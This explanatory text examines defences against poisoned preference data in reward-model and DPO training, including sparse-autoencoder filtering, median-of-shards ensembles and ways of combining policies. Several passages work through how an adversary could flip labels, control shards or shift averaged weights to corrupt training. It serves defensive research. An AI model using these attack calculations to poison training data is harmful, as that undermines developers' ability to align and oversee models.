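Shi and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on their reward models' internal activations. This second network represents the activations as a combination of a few features out of 16,384, many of which people can interpret. They looked for features whose activity differed between preferred and rejected responses, and GPT-4o rated how relevant each was to safety. They kept 32 features and used them to score how clearly each comparison favoured the safer response.

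Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in a three-billion-parameter model. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0% and 94.3%. The gains are small, and the team had not poisoned the data, so the experiment does not test the method as a defence against poisoning. The team also used the same ranking to find which labels would do the most harm if flipped.

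The method also relies on honest labels, because it classifies a feature as safe or unsafe based on which responses the dataset marks as preferred. If an adversary flips most of the labels that involve a feature, the feature's sign changes and the method starts removing honest comparisons.

A sparse autoencoder can also analyse the activations of a DPO policy, but a reward model is easier to study. Its output is a single number, so an analyst can look for the features that raise or lower it, whereas a policy's preferences are spread over the probabilities of thousands of possible next tokens.

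### Taking the median of several reward models

A developer can also split the comparisons into disjoint shards, train a reward model on each, and use the median score. With 21 shards, the median is the 11th score in order, with 10 scores on either side. If the adversary has corrupted at most 10 shards, at least 11 scores are clean. They cannot all fit on one side of the median, so the median stays between the lowest and highest clean scores. With 11 corrupted shards, the adversary can move the median as far as it can move the corrupted scores.

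Suppose each shard contains 100 comparisons of A and B, and A tends to win 75 of them. The reward gaps from clean shards vary around 1.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. If the adversary makes 10 shards favour B, the median becomes the lowest of the 11 clean gaps, typically about 0.73, so the ensemble still favours A.

A guarantee against 10 corrupted shards can cover very few corrupted comparisons, because an adversary who can choose the shards may need only one extreme comparison in each of 11 shards. If flips are the only threat, sharding can even reduce the number an attack needs. In this example the full dataset has 2,100 comparisons, and reversing a single reward model trained on all of them takes 526 flips. Reversing the median takes 26 flips in each of 11 shards, or 286 in total. Assigning comparisons to shards at random after the attack mostly removes this disadvantage,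 because the flips are then spread over all 21 shards.

Sharding protects better when all of an annotator's comparisons go into the same shard. Splitting Anthropic's 42,537 harmlessness comparisons into 21 shards would put about 2,026 in each. A malicious annotator who contributed 212 poisoned comparisons would corrupt one shard, whereas random assignment would put about 10 of them in every shard. The median could withstand 10 such annotators, who together contributed about 5% of all comparisons, even if each ruined a shard. This holds only if the developer can tell annotators apart, because someone with accounts in 11 shards could control the median.

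An ensemble whose members all train on the full dataset has no comparable guarantee, because every member learns from every bad comparison. Lecué and Lerasle describe a method related to the shard median that takes less compute. It trains one model and forms new random blocks of data at each step. It also measures how typical each data point is, which can help find outliers. They demonstrated it on sparse linear regression, so its value for reward models is untested.

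A Bradley-Terry reward is defined only up to a constant for each prompt, so to make scores comparable before taking the median, each model should subtract its score for some fixed response to that prompt. Even then, the guarantee applies to each response's score separately, and the ranking can still be wrong. Suppose 11 clean models give one response scores ranging from 0.5 to 1.5, and each scores a second response 0.2 lower. Ten corrupted models can pull the first response's median down to 0.5 and push the second's up to 1.3, reversing the ranking that all the clean models agree on. A majority vote on each pair would avoid this, but the votes can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

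Fitting 21 reward models on separate shards takes about as much computation as fitting one model of the same size on all the data. Reinforcement learning takes more computation than it would with one reward model, because all 21 must score every sampled response. Once training ends, the developer needs only the policy.

### Combining DPO policies

A developer could train 21 DPO policies on the same shards, but combining them is harder. Taking the median probability for each next token and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 can make a token far more likely than it was under any of the policies. For example, if three uncorrupted policies each give 90% to a different one of three tokens and 10% to a fourth, the medians are 0, 0, 0 and 10%. Rescaling then raises the fourth token's probability to 100%.

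This approach would also require running all 21 policies for every token generated after deployment. At two bytes per weight, 21 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 294 gigabytes. Small LoRA adapters on one shared model would save most of that memory but not the repeated computation. Averaging the policies' weights gives a single model, but one corrupted policy can move the mean arbitrarily far. Taking the median of each weight keeps it within the range of the clean values, but doesn't guarantee that a neural network with that mixture of weights will behave well.

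Combining the policies' implicit rewards is safer. For any response, the median of the 21 rewards lies within the range of the clean ones as long as at most 10 shards are corrupt. The developer could also relabel every comparison in the dataset by a majority vote of the policies and train a final policy on those labels with DPO. That takes roughly the compute of two ordinary DPO runs plus 21 scoring passes over the data, and only one policy has to run after deployment. But the 21 policies then serve as reward models, and the method is no longer DPO in a single step.
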